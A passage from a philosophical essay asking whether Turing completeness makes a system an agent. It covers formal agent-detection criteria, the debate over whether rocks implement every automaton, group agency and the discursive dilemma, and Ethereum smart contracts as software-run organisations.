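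Turing completeness does come into the theory, but on the observer's side. To cover every computable device, Orseau and colleagues consider weighting device programs by the universal prior, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The trouble is that a universal language can also express a planner, a program that takes a goal and works out what to do. If the planner is c bits long, every agent in the theory reappears among the devices with only c bits added to its description, provided its behaviour is computable. Hence

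M_agent / M_device ≤ 2^c,

however long the record is. In a language with a very short planner, nothing could look much more like an agent than like a device. Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that also penalises long running times, though they then have to handicap the agent family to stop almost everything from looking like an agent.

The verdict therefore depends on the observer's language, the lists of goals and rules, and giving each family the same starting probability. It also requires someone to have decided which part of the world is the system and which signals are its inputs and outputs.

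### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from an account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009), which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions to pursue them. Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior commitment, and call a full set of commitments a reference frame.

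The boundary between a person and their surroundings can shift. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include when we describe causes and effects. Whether it adapts depends on what kind of change we count. A chess program that always gives the same reply to the same position adapts to its opponent if any change of output counts, but never adapts if only a change in its rule counts.

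Goals cause the most trouble. Abel and colleagues point out that we could ascribe the goal of setting a room to 20 degrees even to a broken thermostat whose output never changes, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a well-known result from research on inferring goals from behaviour. If a system gets zero reward whatever it does, all its actions are equally good, so any behaviour pursues this empty goal perfectly.

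Orseau and colleagues' method offers some protection here. An agent that found all four moves equally good would choose among them at random, so its chance of taking any particular ten-step path would be 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. A goal compatible with every path therefore predicts each one poorly, and a more specific goal will usually predict the path better. Still, as Abel and colleagues point out, preferring goals that predict well is itself a commitment.

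Abel and colleagues' description of these commitments as arbitrary seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the road as the frame, a car has a definite speed that we can measure. Similarly, once we specify which disturbances matter, we can test a thermostat by opening a window and seeing whether the heater comes on. The working thermostat passes this test and the broken one fails, although both would fail if we included power cuts. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

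If they are right, the identity claim has a further problem. A universal machine may be an agent under one standard for what counts as a meaningful goal and not under another, even if the machine and the code that makes it universal stay the same. Its universality therefore can't determine whether it is an agent.

Some social scientists go further and treat agency as something people attribute to one another and to machines. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject the assumption that agency is a property of an individual system. They cite a study in which only some of the people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent, and they warn that calling software an agent can help companies shift blame onto it. That is a good reason to watch how people use the word. But people can agree on a useless attribution, as when a whole village thinks its volcano is angry, so we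 still need a way to tell whether an attribution helps us predict or control anything.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

When we say that a chess program is running in Life, we assume there is a fact about which program a thing is running. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle have argued that there is no such fact, or that it is trivial. According to Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, and Searle claimed that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor.

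Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every automaton without input. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock's exact physical state never repeats, because outside influences keep changing it slightly. We can therefore divide the seven minutes into stretches s₁ to s₇, each with its own set of physical states. To have the rock run an automaton that goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A, we define A as "being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "being in s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through the right sequence. A similar definition works for any other automaton without input. If running an agent's program were enough to make something an agent, the rock would be an agent.

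Searle concluded more broadly, in *The New York Review of Books*, that almost anything can be described in computational terms and that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He thought the question of whether the brain is intrinsically a digital computer did not yet have a clear meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he distinguished it from the question of whether a computer could simulate the brain's operations, a distinction similar to the one between the identity claim and the possibility claim.

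Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system runs a program only if it would also have behaved correctly under conditions that did not occur. The rock's states happened to follow one another in the right order. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that Putnam's definition doesn't cover. The automaton may also have rules it never used during those seven minutes, such as "from C, go to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

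Chalmers then found that his requirement was easier to meet than it looked. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for the part of the automaton that Putnam covered. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a part he left out, and so on until every state of the automaton has a counterpart. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every finite automaton without input. Chalmers concluded that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because a person, unlike a wind-up toy or a video recording, would have acted differently if the world had been different.

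Automata with input are harder to imitate, because the clock goes through the same states whatever happens around it. But if a system keeps a list of all its inputs, every possible history puts it in a different physical state, and we can again label those states as we like. Suppose one machine always outputs 0, while another works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0. If the first machine is given a dial and a list of its inputs, it implements the second.

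To close the loophole, Chalmers required a match between parts as well as whole states. The program's state has several components, like the squares of a tape or the cells of a grid. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each region must change as the program prescribes, depending on the others. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program. Dividing the state into parts changes the automaton's organisation but not what it can compute, since every finite automaton with parts can be simulated by one without them.

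Not everyone accepts that unused possibilities matter. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited time every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program, which is a weaker version of Putnam's result. Chalmers also mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that it would be strange for a person's conscious experience to change if someone blocked a connection their brain wasn't using at the time.

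That argument may have some force for consciousness, but it has little for agency. Suppose someone jams a thermostat's switch while the room is at a steady 20 degrees. For the next hour, the sequence of states is the same as it would have been. Yet the thermostat can no longer keep the room warm, as opening a window would show. Saying that something copes with a range of disturbances is a claim about what it would do in conditions that may never occur.

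A universal machine doesn't count as a chess player just because it would play chess with a different tape, even when we consider what a system would do in situations that never arise. For a chess program, the situations that matter are different moves by its opponent. Putting a new program on the tape replaces the system being tested.

Dennett's standard gives another answer to Putnam. Nobody can tell which physical states belong to s₅ until the rock has been through them, so the definition of A has to grow with every minute. The definition is no shorter than a record of what the rock did, and nobody can use it to predict the rock's state at 12:08. The clock machine discussed by Krumm and Müller has a similar defect, because whoever reads its output does all the computing. In Dennett's chess example, by contrast, the observer decides which gliders stand for which moves and can then use the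 same code to predict later moves.

Shagrir argues that even on Chalmers's theory, one system can implement several automata at the same time, so a milder ambiguity remains. For example, an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only if both its inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if high stands for 0. If the output controls a heater, though, the heater comes on in the same conditions under both readings. A goal that involves real effects on the surroundings is therefore less open to reinterpretation than one that consists entirely of symbols, such as winning a game of chess inside a computer.

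### Accounts that look to organisation

Block's lookup table would pass a purely behavioural test as easily as the agent it copied, so many writers have looked for agency in a system's organisation. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), for example, describes agency as depending on how a system's capacities are organised and sustained over time, as well as on what the system does.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account of agency requires individuality, an asymmetry between the system and its surroundings, and norms. Individuality means that the system is a distinct thing. The asymmetry means that the system sometimes acts on its surroundings, rather than only being acted on by them. Abel and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it with a bird that flaps its wings. Norms make some outcomes count as successes for the system and others as failures.

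A universal machine with no program has nothing that could serve as a norm. If it prints a 1 instead of a 0, it hasn't failed at anything. A thermostat can fail to warm a room, but that norm comes from whoever designed it and set its dial. Whether the thermostat satisfies the account therefore depends on whether a norm from outside is good enough.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) say it isn't right to ascribe goals to a program, because only living things act on their own behalf and so are true agents. They find the intentional stance inadequate because it only treats organisms as if they had agency.

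Their positive account rests on what they call organisational closure. A living cell makes the parts that keep it going. Its enzymes enable the reactions that produce more enzymes, its membrane controls what enters, and the materials that enter help to maintain the membrane. Each process depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own parts. The cell's most basic goal is to go on producing itself. If it fails, it dies, so some things really are good or bad for it, even though it has no thoughts about them.

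Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can pick out what is relevant to a problem, and that they can't be doing this by computation alone. They say that an algorithm operates in a "small world", where someone has already settled what the possible situations and actions are. An organism lives in a large world, with no definite list of the features that might matter, so it has to pick out the relevant ones before it can solve a problem. An algorithm for doing this would need a list of candidates to search, another algorithm would have to draw up that list, and so on without end.

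They support this with a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that no algorithmic model can completely capture a system whose parts produce one another in this circular way. They accept that programs can imitate aspects of an organism's behaviour, and claim only that a program will always leave something out. If the conjecture is right, the first premise of the inference from universality to agency, that a Turing machine can compute an agent's behaviour, would be false of every living agent, and even the possibility claim would cover only imitations.

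### The computationalist reply

The best reply starts with the simplest organism that Jaeger and colleagues discuss, a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison by altering how often its flagella change their motion. They describe this as an evolved habit, shaped by generations of trial and error, with few alternatives and very little flexibility. Yet they count it as a basic case of picking out what is relevant. A short program could produce the same behaviour by keeping its direction while the concentration of food rises and changing direction when it doesn't. The bacterium avoids the endless series of algorithms because evolution has already settled what it responds to. A program can avoid it in the same way if a programmer or selection settles what the program responds to. Selection did this for the evolved programs that checked register D.

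Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the short program covers only one situation, while no finite list covers everything that might matter to a living thing. That may be true, but bacteria don't cover everything either. They sometimes follow a sugar gradient and find no food at the top. The argument shows at most that no algorithm handles relevance perfectly in every possible situation. To show that organisms aren't computational, Jaeger and colleagues would have to identify something organisms do that no algorithm could do. They compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those theorems limit formal systems and don't show that any living thing is free of the same limits.

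Circular dependence isn't beyond computation either. Suppose the amounts of two substances depend on each other:

x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1.

Neither value can be found before the other, but a program can start with both at 0 and apply the equations repeatedly. Each value then becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. This example shows that parts can define one another without making a system uncomputable. It doesn't prove that a program could simulate a whole cell, which is vastly more complicated. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton is a closer parallel to a cell, because it builds the machinery that builds it, in a world that a computer can simulate exactly.

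The conclusion Jaeger and colleagues draw from Rosen's conjecture is also bold. They acknowledge that it would make the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis false, since a cell would be a physical process that no computation could fully capture. They may be right, but they don't identify any reaction in a cell that departs from what a simulation would predict. Until someone finds one, it seems more likely that the conjecture relies on too strict a sense of "completely".

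Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that a simulated cell doesn't feed itself. The computer running it needs electricity whether the simulated cell thrives or dies. But that is an objection to simulations, and a computationalist needn't claim that a simulation has everything the original has. Nobody has built a robot that finds its own fuel and makes its own spare parts, including parts for the computer that controls it, but nothing in the idea of organisational closure seems to rule one out. If such a robot's controller failed, the robot would break down for good, so it would have something at stake in much the same way as a bacterium.

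One can therefore accept much of the organisational account without accepting that agency is beyond computation. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may die, whereas a cold room does a thermostat no harm. This difference is real, and one can reasonably reserve the word "agent" for things whose survival depends on what they do, or use it more loosely, as the working definition does. On either usage, whether a system is an agent depends on what it maintains and how, and being able to run every program doesn't give it anything to maintain.

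### The accounts compared

The table applies each account to three systems. Some verdicts are the writers' own, such as Orseau and colleagues' view of the thermostat. The others follow from applying the writers' standards. The universal machine has no program on its tape.

| Account | Universal machine | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: aims make behaviour easier to predict | No, because there is no aim to predict from | Only just | Yes |
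| Orseau and colleagues: "agent" explains the record better than "device" | No, because there is no goal-directed record to explain | Close to even | Yes, if winning is among the goals considered |
| Abel and colleagues: agency depends on the frame | Only in a frame that allows empty goals | Yes, if reacting to temperature counts as adapting | Yes, if replying to moves counts as adapting |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: individuality, asymmetry and norms | No, because it has no norms | Only if a designer's norm is enough | Only if a designer's norm is enough |
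| Jaeger and colleagues: the system produces itself and sets its own goals | No | No | No |

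## Organisations as computers and as group agents

Unlike the parts of a thermostat or a chess program, the people in an office have their own goals, so when an office seems to want something, it is hard to tell whether the goal belongs to the office, its staff or whoever set it up. It helps to start with an office where the staff's wishes don't affect the work.

### Clerks who run Rule 110

Turing modelled his machine on a man calculating a number who could stop after any step and leave himself a note with instructions for continuing. In the passage that Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) quotes, the note and what is already on the paper together completely determine how far the calculation has progressed.

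It then makes no difference who resumes the work. A hundred clerks working in relay would produce the same figures as one man working alone, even if each clerk did only a single step.

An office can also divide the work between desks. Suppose clerks sit in a long row, each with a sheet of paper marked 0 or 1 and a copy of Rule 110's eight lines. When a bell rings, every clerk reads the left neighbour's digit, their own and the right neighbour's, finds the matching line and writes the new digit on a fresh sheet. At a second bell, they all replace their old sheets with the fresh ones. Without the second bell, a slow clerk could read a neighbour's new digit by mistake. If only one clerk has a 1, she reads 010 and writes a 1. The clerk on her left reads 001 and also writes a 1, while the clerk on her right reads 100 and writes a 0, so the row now has two 1s.

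Cook's proof applies to this office as much as to cells on a screen. If the row of desks never ends and someone lays out the first sheets using Cook's compiler, the office can run any program. Each clerk only has to read three digits and look them up.

An office of 100 clerks, seated in a ring so that everyone has two neighbours, is much weaker. Each sheet has two possible values, so the office has

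2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

configurations. At one step per second, running through them all would take about 4 × 10²² years. But the office must repeat itself in the end, so strictly it is a finite automaton.

Hiring more clerks doesn't change this unless the hiring never stops. The effect of a missing desk can spread by one desk per step, so the office needs t extra clerks on each side, or 100 + 2t in all, to keep the middle 100 sheets as they would be in Cook's endless row for t steps. A day's work at one step per second would take 172,900 clerks. One clerk could do the work instead, as in Turing's model, but only with an archive that could grow without limit.

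### What the office wants

Suppose every sheet in the ring shows a 0. By the last line of the rule, 000 gives 0, so the sheets never change. We can test whether the office aims to keep them at 0 as we would test a thermostat, by disturbing it. If someone changes one sheet to a 1, the clerk to the left writes a 1 at the next step, then the clerk to the left of that one does too. The 1s spread, and nobody does anything to bring the zeros back.

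Other guesses also fail, because the endless office, like any universal machine, can play chess to win or to lose while following the same rule. The person who laid out the sheets had a purpose, and the chess program may have a goal, but nobody could discover either by reading the rule.

The clerks have their own goals, such as earning their wages and getting home on time, but these don't affect what they write on the sheets as long as they apply the rule. If the clerks go on strike, the work stops, and nothing in the rule tells anyone to find replacements. An ordinary firm would start hiring. It can respond this way because of how people have organised it, and it needs only a finite staff and finite records to do so.

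If an inspector is added who checks every new sheet against the rule and corrects mistakes before the second bell, the office has something like a goal, because it applies its rule correctly even when some clerks are careless. But an inspector would give the same sort of goal to an office in which each clerk only copies the left-hand neighbour's digit, even though that office can't compute anything.

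### Bureaucracies as artificial intelligences

Real bureaucracies do seem to pursue goals. The forum post *Using existing Strong AIs as case studies* argues that they are already "Strong AIs", a term that usually means machines with intelligence comparable to ours. On this view, the decision-making system of a company, government, charity or political party is a program that runs on human brains. Tracing a bureaucracy's decisions to individual people doesn't show that the bureaucracy decided nothing, the post argues, because we can also trace a person's decisions to single neurons and still say that the person decided. The post adds that bureaucracies have evolved to steer people's decisions towards the bureaucracies' own ends, often at the expense of the people who work in them. It acknowledges that these claims rest partly on a hunch.

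The comparison with neurons answers the objection that nothing made of decision-makers could itself make decisions, but it doesn't show that a bureaucracy makes them. A traffic jam also results from many individual decisions, yet it has no goals of its own.

The first reply asked what we should expect to observe if the claim were true. The author expected a bureaucracy to have a "personality", a team spirit that leads it to prefer solutions that preserve its identity over those that work best. A commenter objected that nobody would have predicted this from the idea of strong AI without first looking at bureaucracies. Others asked how to test for it. Researchers can use a mirror to test whether an animal recognises itself, but there is no obvious equivalent for a tax office. One commenter didn't know how to ask a corporation to play chess.

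The suggestion about identity can be tested, though. Suppose a department replaces its entire staff over twenty years while using whatever means are available to fight off every attempt to close it. The department seems to have a goal of its own, but each new set of managers may have defended it to keep their jobs. To rule this out, we would need a case in which the organisation holds a position that its members don't hold.

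Several commenters doubted that bureaucracies are intelligent enough to count, pointing out that they often do things that would look insane in a person with the same goal. One said that a corporation's algorithms are very simple and "consist mostly of calls to human black boxes". This describes much office work well. For example, a rule may tell a clerk to grant a licence if the applicant is of good character, which leaves the clerk with the difficult task of judging character. The Rule 110 office, by contrast, makes no use of its clerks' judgement.

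The black-box objection counts against calling bureaucracies strong AIs, but it counts less against calling them agents, because an agent can be very simple. Another commenter said that most bureaucracies are dumber than mice, and someone replied that a creature can have a simple mind and complex limbs. A bureaucracy with highly skilled staff might fit that description.

One commenter mentioned that Shalizi, Wolfram's critic, holds a darker version of the same idea, in which vast information-processing systems already control us and have a drive to expand. Another replied that people have said similar things about being controlled by genes, God and the Devil. This is a reason to be wary of how naturally the story comes to mind, though it doesn't refute the claim about bureaucracies.

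In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List suggests that we can view some organisations as special cases of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. He thinks firms, courts and states can meet these conditions even if their members disagree deeply, but people who happen to be walking down a street do not. He also excludes workers on strike, because we can explain a strike by what each worker wants.

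The Rule 110 office fails List's test as it stands. Its sheets could represent something if a person chose a code for them, but the rule alone doesn't make them represent anything or give the office a goal.

### The discursive dilemma

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit found a way for a group to hold a view that its members don't share. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) starts from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q). Three judges vote as follows.

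| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view in every column, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. Only Judge A belongs to both the majority that found a valid contract and the majority that found a breach.

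List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because the group must choose between following its members on every question and being consistent. The problem isn't rare. Each judge has four possible combinations of views on p and q, so three judges have 4³ = 64 possible combinations between them, and the majorities conflict in six of these.

In another of their examples, a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Three employees own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third thinks the loss unbearable, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the company reasons from its majority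 views, it will buy the guard.

### Why no better voting rule removes the problem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They place three conditions on any procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's.

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of members' views, provided each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set of views.
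- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also want the group's judgments to be rational, meaning complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if the group accepts each proposition on the agenda or its negation, consistent if it never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts whatever follows from its other judgments. The theorem is that no procedure meets all these requirements if the agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and "not both p and q".

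The proof for three members is short. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same verdict. In the judges' case, p, q and "not both p and q" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept all three, because they contradict one another. If it rejects all three, it must accept "p and q" to be complete, because it has rejected "not both p and q". But p follows from "p and q", so it must also accept p, which it has rejected. The proof doesn't assume that two votes out of three are enough to win, so changing the number of votes required doesn't avoid the contradiction.

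The result resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings of options into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, List and Pettit say that the two theorems are related but neither follows trivially from the other.

Groups are consistent in practice, but only by giving something up. They can give up anonymity and let one person's judgments settle every question. The group's views are then consistent if that person's are, but they are no longer the group's own in any interesting sense. A group can also avoid the problem if its members' disagreements follow the right pattern. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the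 middle is then always in the majority, so the majority view is always that person's view and is just as consistent.

A group can also give up completeness by requiring more than a bare majority. If there are k questions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a proposition passes only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it. With three questions, fewer than a third of the members can reject any one proposition that passes. If three propositions pass, at least one member must accept all three, so they can't contradict one another. For three judges and three questions, however, more than two-thirds means all three judges. In the case above, there is no proposition that all three accept, so the court would have no opinion on any of the questions.

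The most useful way for a court or committee to avoid inconsistency is to give up systematicity. In the premise-based procedure, the members vote only on p and on q, and the group accepts whatever follows. If the court finds that there was a contract and a breach, it holds the defendant liable, whatever the judges think about liability. The members must first agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit admit that the members may not agree. The court could also restore consistency by keeping its majority views on the contract and on liability and concluding that there was no breach, although two of the three judges think there was.

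### How little computing the repair takes

The premise-based procedure requires very little computation. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the judges' votes on p, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ for their votes on q. The majority of three votes is

maj(a, b, c) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The court's verdict is

maj(p₁, p₂, p₃) ∧ maj(q₁, q₂, q₃).

An engineer could build this from eleven two-input logic gates or replace it with a 64-row table. It needs no memory and is far from Turing complete, yet it gives a coherent position to a court that would otherwise contradict itself. The endless Rule 110 office can compute any computable function, but it has no position on any question until someone gives it one.

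The eleven gates are not an agent either. In a box with six switches, they would just turn a light on and off. The function contributes to agency only if the group treats the result as its view and acts on it. Suppose the three employees adopt the purchase as the company's decision. When the supplier goes bankrupt, the treasurer, who may have voted against the purchase, orders the guard from another firm because the company still holds that the danger is serious and that a guard would work. The company is now pursuing a goal despite a disturbance, and none of the three employees would have chosen that goal alone.

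The company uses far more than eleven gates, since three human brains worked out whether the danger was serious, which is the point about black boxes again. But those brains were just as powerful when the majority views contradicted one another. The company became a better candidate for agency when its judgments began to fit together and guide what it did, although its computing power hardly changed.

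Groups also have to stay consistent over time, which takes some memory. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it discusses cuts to other spending in September, it can't simply count votes, because its earlier decisions bear on the answer and it has to uphold or revise them. But the party doesn't need unlimited memory. If it has twenty yes-or-no questions on its agenda, and has accepted, rejected or not yet considered each one, its record has at most 3²⁰ possible states, or about 3.5 billion.

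The order of the questions can make a difference too. Suppose the three judges were instead a committee that takes one question at a time and follows the majority unless its past decisions already settle the answer. If it starts with p and then q, it accepts both, and so must accept "p and q". If it starts with "p and q", it rejects that, then accepts p, and so must reject q. Two committees whose members have the same opinions can therefore hold different views because they took the questions in a different order.

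### Institutions with only minimal agency

A group that reasons from its own past decisions may still be a much simpler agent than its members. Enactivism explains mind and agency by starting from how living things maintain themselves. One enactivist proposal is that if some institutions are agents, their agency is minimal, closer to that of simple organisms than to that of a person with full-blown intentions.

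Enactivists describe minimal agency in two ways. In one, which draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, a minimal agent has the goal of continuing to exist. In the other, a minimal agent responds to precedent, and its norms come from what it has done before.

The forward-looking version fits organisms better than institutions. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself dies, but a commission set up to write one report may finish it and dissolve on schedule without having failed. Functionalist sociologists explain institutions by what they contribute to society, but that contribution needn't be the institution's own goal. For example, an army may hold a country together without having that as a goal.

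Precedent is a better guide for institutions such as courts. A court that has ruled one way on a type of contract treats a contrary ruling as a mistake, or at least something it must justify. This norm comes from the court's own record, as the political party's commitments do in List and Pettit's example, whereas the thermostat's norm comes from its designer's dial. The present judges may dislike the court's norm.

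The record has to affect what the institution does next, since even a filing cabinet contains a record. This condition needs care, because the sheets in the Rule 110 office also depend on the sheets from earlier steps. But the next row follows from the current one whatever it is, and no row can conflict with an earlier decision. A court can break a precedent and then have to explain why, whereas the office has nothing that works as a precedent for it to follow or break.

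This kind of agency is modest. A court can extend old rulings to cases nobody foresaw, which is a little like open-endedness, but it usually acts only when someone brings a case.

### The view that only members act

Individualists deny that even this much agency belongs to the institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes several versions of this view, of which Kirk Ludwig's is the simplest. When we say that the Supreme Court of the United States ruled segregation unconstitutional, we seem to ascribe an action to the court itself. Ludwig holds that what the court does at any time is what the justices serving at that time do. The court could have had different members, but "the president of the United States" could also have referred to a different person, and we don't infer from this that there is an extra agent besides the president.

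Seumas Miller analyses organisations as layers of joint action. In a battle, a mortar squad destroys the enemy's guns, pilots provide cover and infantry take the ground. Within each unit, individuals act together for an end that each has, and the units' successes together achieve the larger end of defeating the enemy. This analysis works well for a committed army, but less well for an office whose clerks are there only for the pay and may not know or care what the office is for. Miller can reply that an end may be implicit in what people do, but the more loosely we understand "having an end", the less the explanation depends on anything in the clerks' minds.

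Miller and other critics also deny that the discursive dilemma reveals any reasoning by the group. Each member reasons about the premises and commits to a voting procedure as an individual. The procedure may then produce a result that the members didn't expect or want, just as friends who toss a coin to choose a restaurant may end up somewhere none of them likes.

The critics are right that all the thinking happens in people's heads. When the court derives liability from its two majorities, a person has to notice the majorities and draw the conclusion. But if that person is Judge B, who thinks there was no breach, she can't work out what the court is committed to by consulting her own opinion of the case. The coin toss is different because its result doesn't have to be consistent with any earlier decisions.

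Michael Bratman takes a position between the two sides. He describes institutions as webs of social rules, including rules for making decisions, and explains those rules by what individuals intend and are willing to go along with. But he also thinks institutions can have intentions. If a medical supplier's procedures produce a decision to send supplies to a customer, and that decision then plays the role that an intention plays in a person's planning, it is the company's intention, whether or not the company has a mind.

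List treats group agents as real because the social sciences can't do without them. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by assuming it maximises profit, and scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If we must ascribe goals to a firm to explain what it does, List argues, we have a provisional reason to believe it has them.

It isn't obvious that we must ascribe beliefs to an organisation to predict what it will do. Anyone who knows the three judges' votes on p and q, and the court's procedure, can predict the verdict without ascribing beliefs to the court. For a company with 50,000 employees, nobody could collect the equivalent information, and "it will raise its prices if its costs go up" may be the best prediction available. Ascribing beliefs is then extremely useful, though perhaps not indispensable in principle. Boer and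 Sileno (2018), in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, likewise observe that an organisation can look like a single actor from outside and an arrangement of roles from inside. They say that the intentional stance is more prone to error than other approaches, but gives informative predictions with reasonable effort. That would be enough for Dennett, but not for List, who treats successful interpretation as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one.

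Individualists might still argue that the members' attitudes determine the group's. List accepts a version of this. He thinks the members' attitudes as a whole can determine the group's attitudes as a whole, even though their views on a single proposition don't determine the group's view on it. The philosopher Brian Epstein argues that even this concedes too much. What the Supreme Court does depends on its justices' votes, but also on the Constitution and the acts that give those votes their effect, which other people made. In a country without those laws, the same people could have the same thoughts and raise the same hands without issuing a ruling.

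The dispute has practical consequences when an organisation does harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found very poor safety procedures throughout the company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List, following Pettit, suggests that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap. A shortage of people to blame isn't evidence that there was another agent, though holding the company responsible may still be good policy. To show that the company was an agent, we would have to find attitudes of its own that guided its actions. Since it was so careless at every level, it may have had a settled aim of running ferries on time but no view about safety.

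## Organisations run by software

A company's rules usually need people to apply them. If three employees vote to buy a safety guard, someone has to count the votes and pay the supplier. Ethereum, a computer network launched in 2015, lets people write such rules as programs that count the votes and make the payment. The language for these programs is Turing complete, so if Turing completeness could make an institution an agent, Ethereum would be a good place to look for examples.

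### Contracts and gas

Ethereum's computers keep copies of a shared ledger, called a blockchain. It records how much ether, the network's currency, each account holds. People control some accounts with secret keys, and programs called smart contracts control the others. When a contract receives a message, it runs its code, which may change its records, send ether or message other contracts. Every computer that checks the ledger runs the same code, so they can all agree on the result.

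A smart contract runs only when it receives a message, whereas even a thermostat takes readings without being prompted. The first message in any series has to come from an account controlled by a private key. A contract written to pay the rent on the first of the month will miss the payment unless a person, or their software, sends it a message that day.

*Termination of Ethereum's Smart Contracts*, by Genet, Jensen and Sauvage, explains that the language of Bitcoin, an older blockchain, has no loops because programs that never stopped could prevent the network from adding new entries. Ethereum's language does have loops, and because of the halting problem, no general test can identify every program that would run forever. Ethereum therefore charges for each step in units called gas, and whoever sends the message sets a maximum. An addition costs three units, so a run with 1,000 units can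 include at most 333 additions. If the gas runs out before the program finishes, the machine undoes the program's changes, but the sender still pays.

Genet and colleagues gave the first computer-checked proof that gas makes every run end. The proof would be straightforward if gas for a call to another contract were deducted immediately, since every instruction uses gas except three that end the contract's run. But Ethereum's official specification deducts the gas for a call only when the call returns, so a contract could call itself repeatedly without using any gas. A limit of 1,024 unfinished calls stops this, so the proof has to track those calls as well as the gas.

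*Understanding the Yellow Paper's EVM Specifications* describes Ethereum's machine as "only quasi-Turing-complete" because each run must be paid for with gas. Stanford lecture slides also mention a maximum for each block (a batch of new entries), so nobody can buy a single run of unlimited length. However, a contract can save its place in permanent storage, as Turing's calculating man left himself a note, and someone can then pay for another run. With unlimited storage and payments, a series of runs could carry out any computation. The universal machine would still stop when people stopped paying, and being universal would not lead it to look for more money.

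Contracts also make little use of Turing completeness. Of all the contracts Ethereum's designers had thought of, only one needed a loop, and they could have replaced even that one with 26 copies of a single line. They kept loops partly because banning them would not have limited how long programs could run. Suppose contract 0 calls contract 1 twice, contract 1 calls contract 2 twice, and so on up to contract 50. No contract contains a loop, but calling contract 0 once makes contract 50 run 2⁵⁰ times, or more than a million billion. Even without loops, Ethereum would have needed something like gas to limit computation.

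### Who makes the decisions

In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's creators, sorted organisations of this kind by who makes their decisions. In what he calls a decentralised organisation, people make the decisions and code records and enforces them, as when shareholders elect a board by voting through a contract. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, the software in some way makes decisions for itself but still relies on people for tasks it can't do. An autonomous agent doesn't need any particular person to be involved, or even to know that it exists. Buterin's example is a computer virus.

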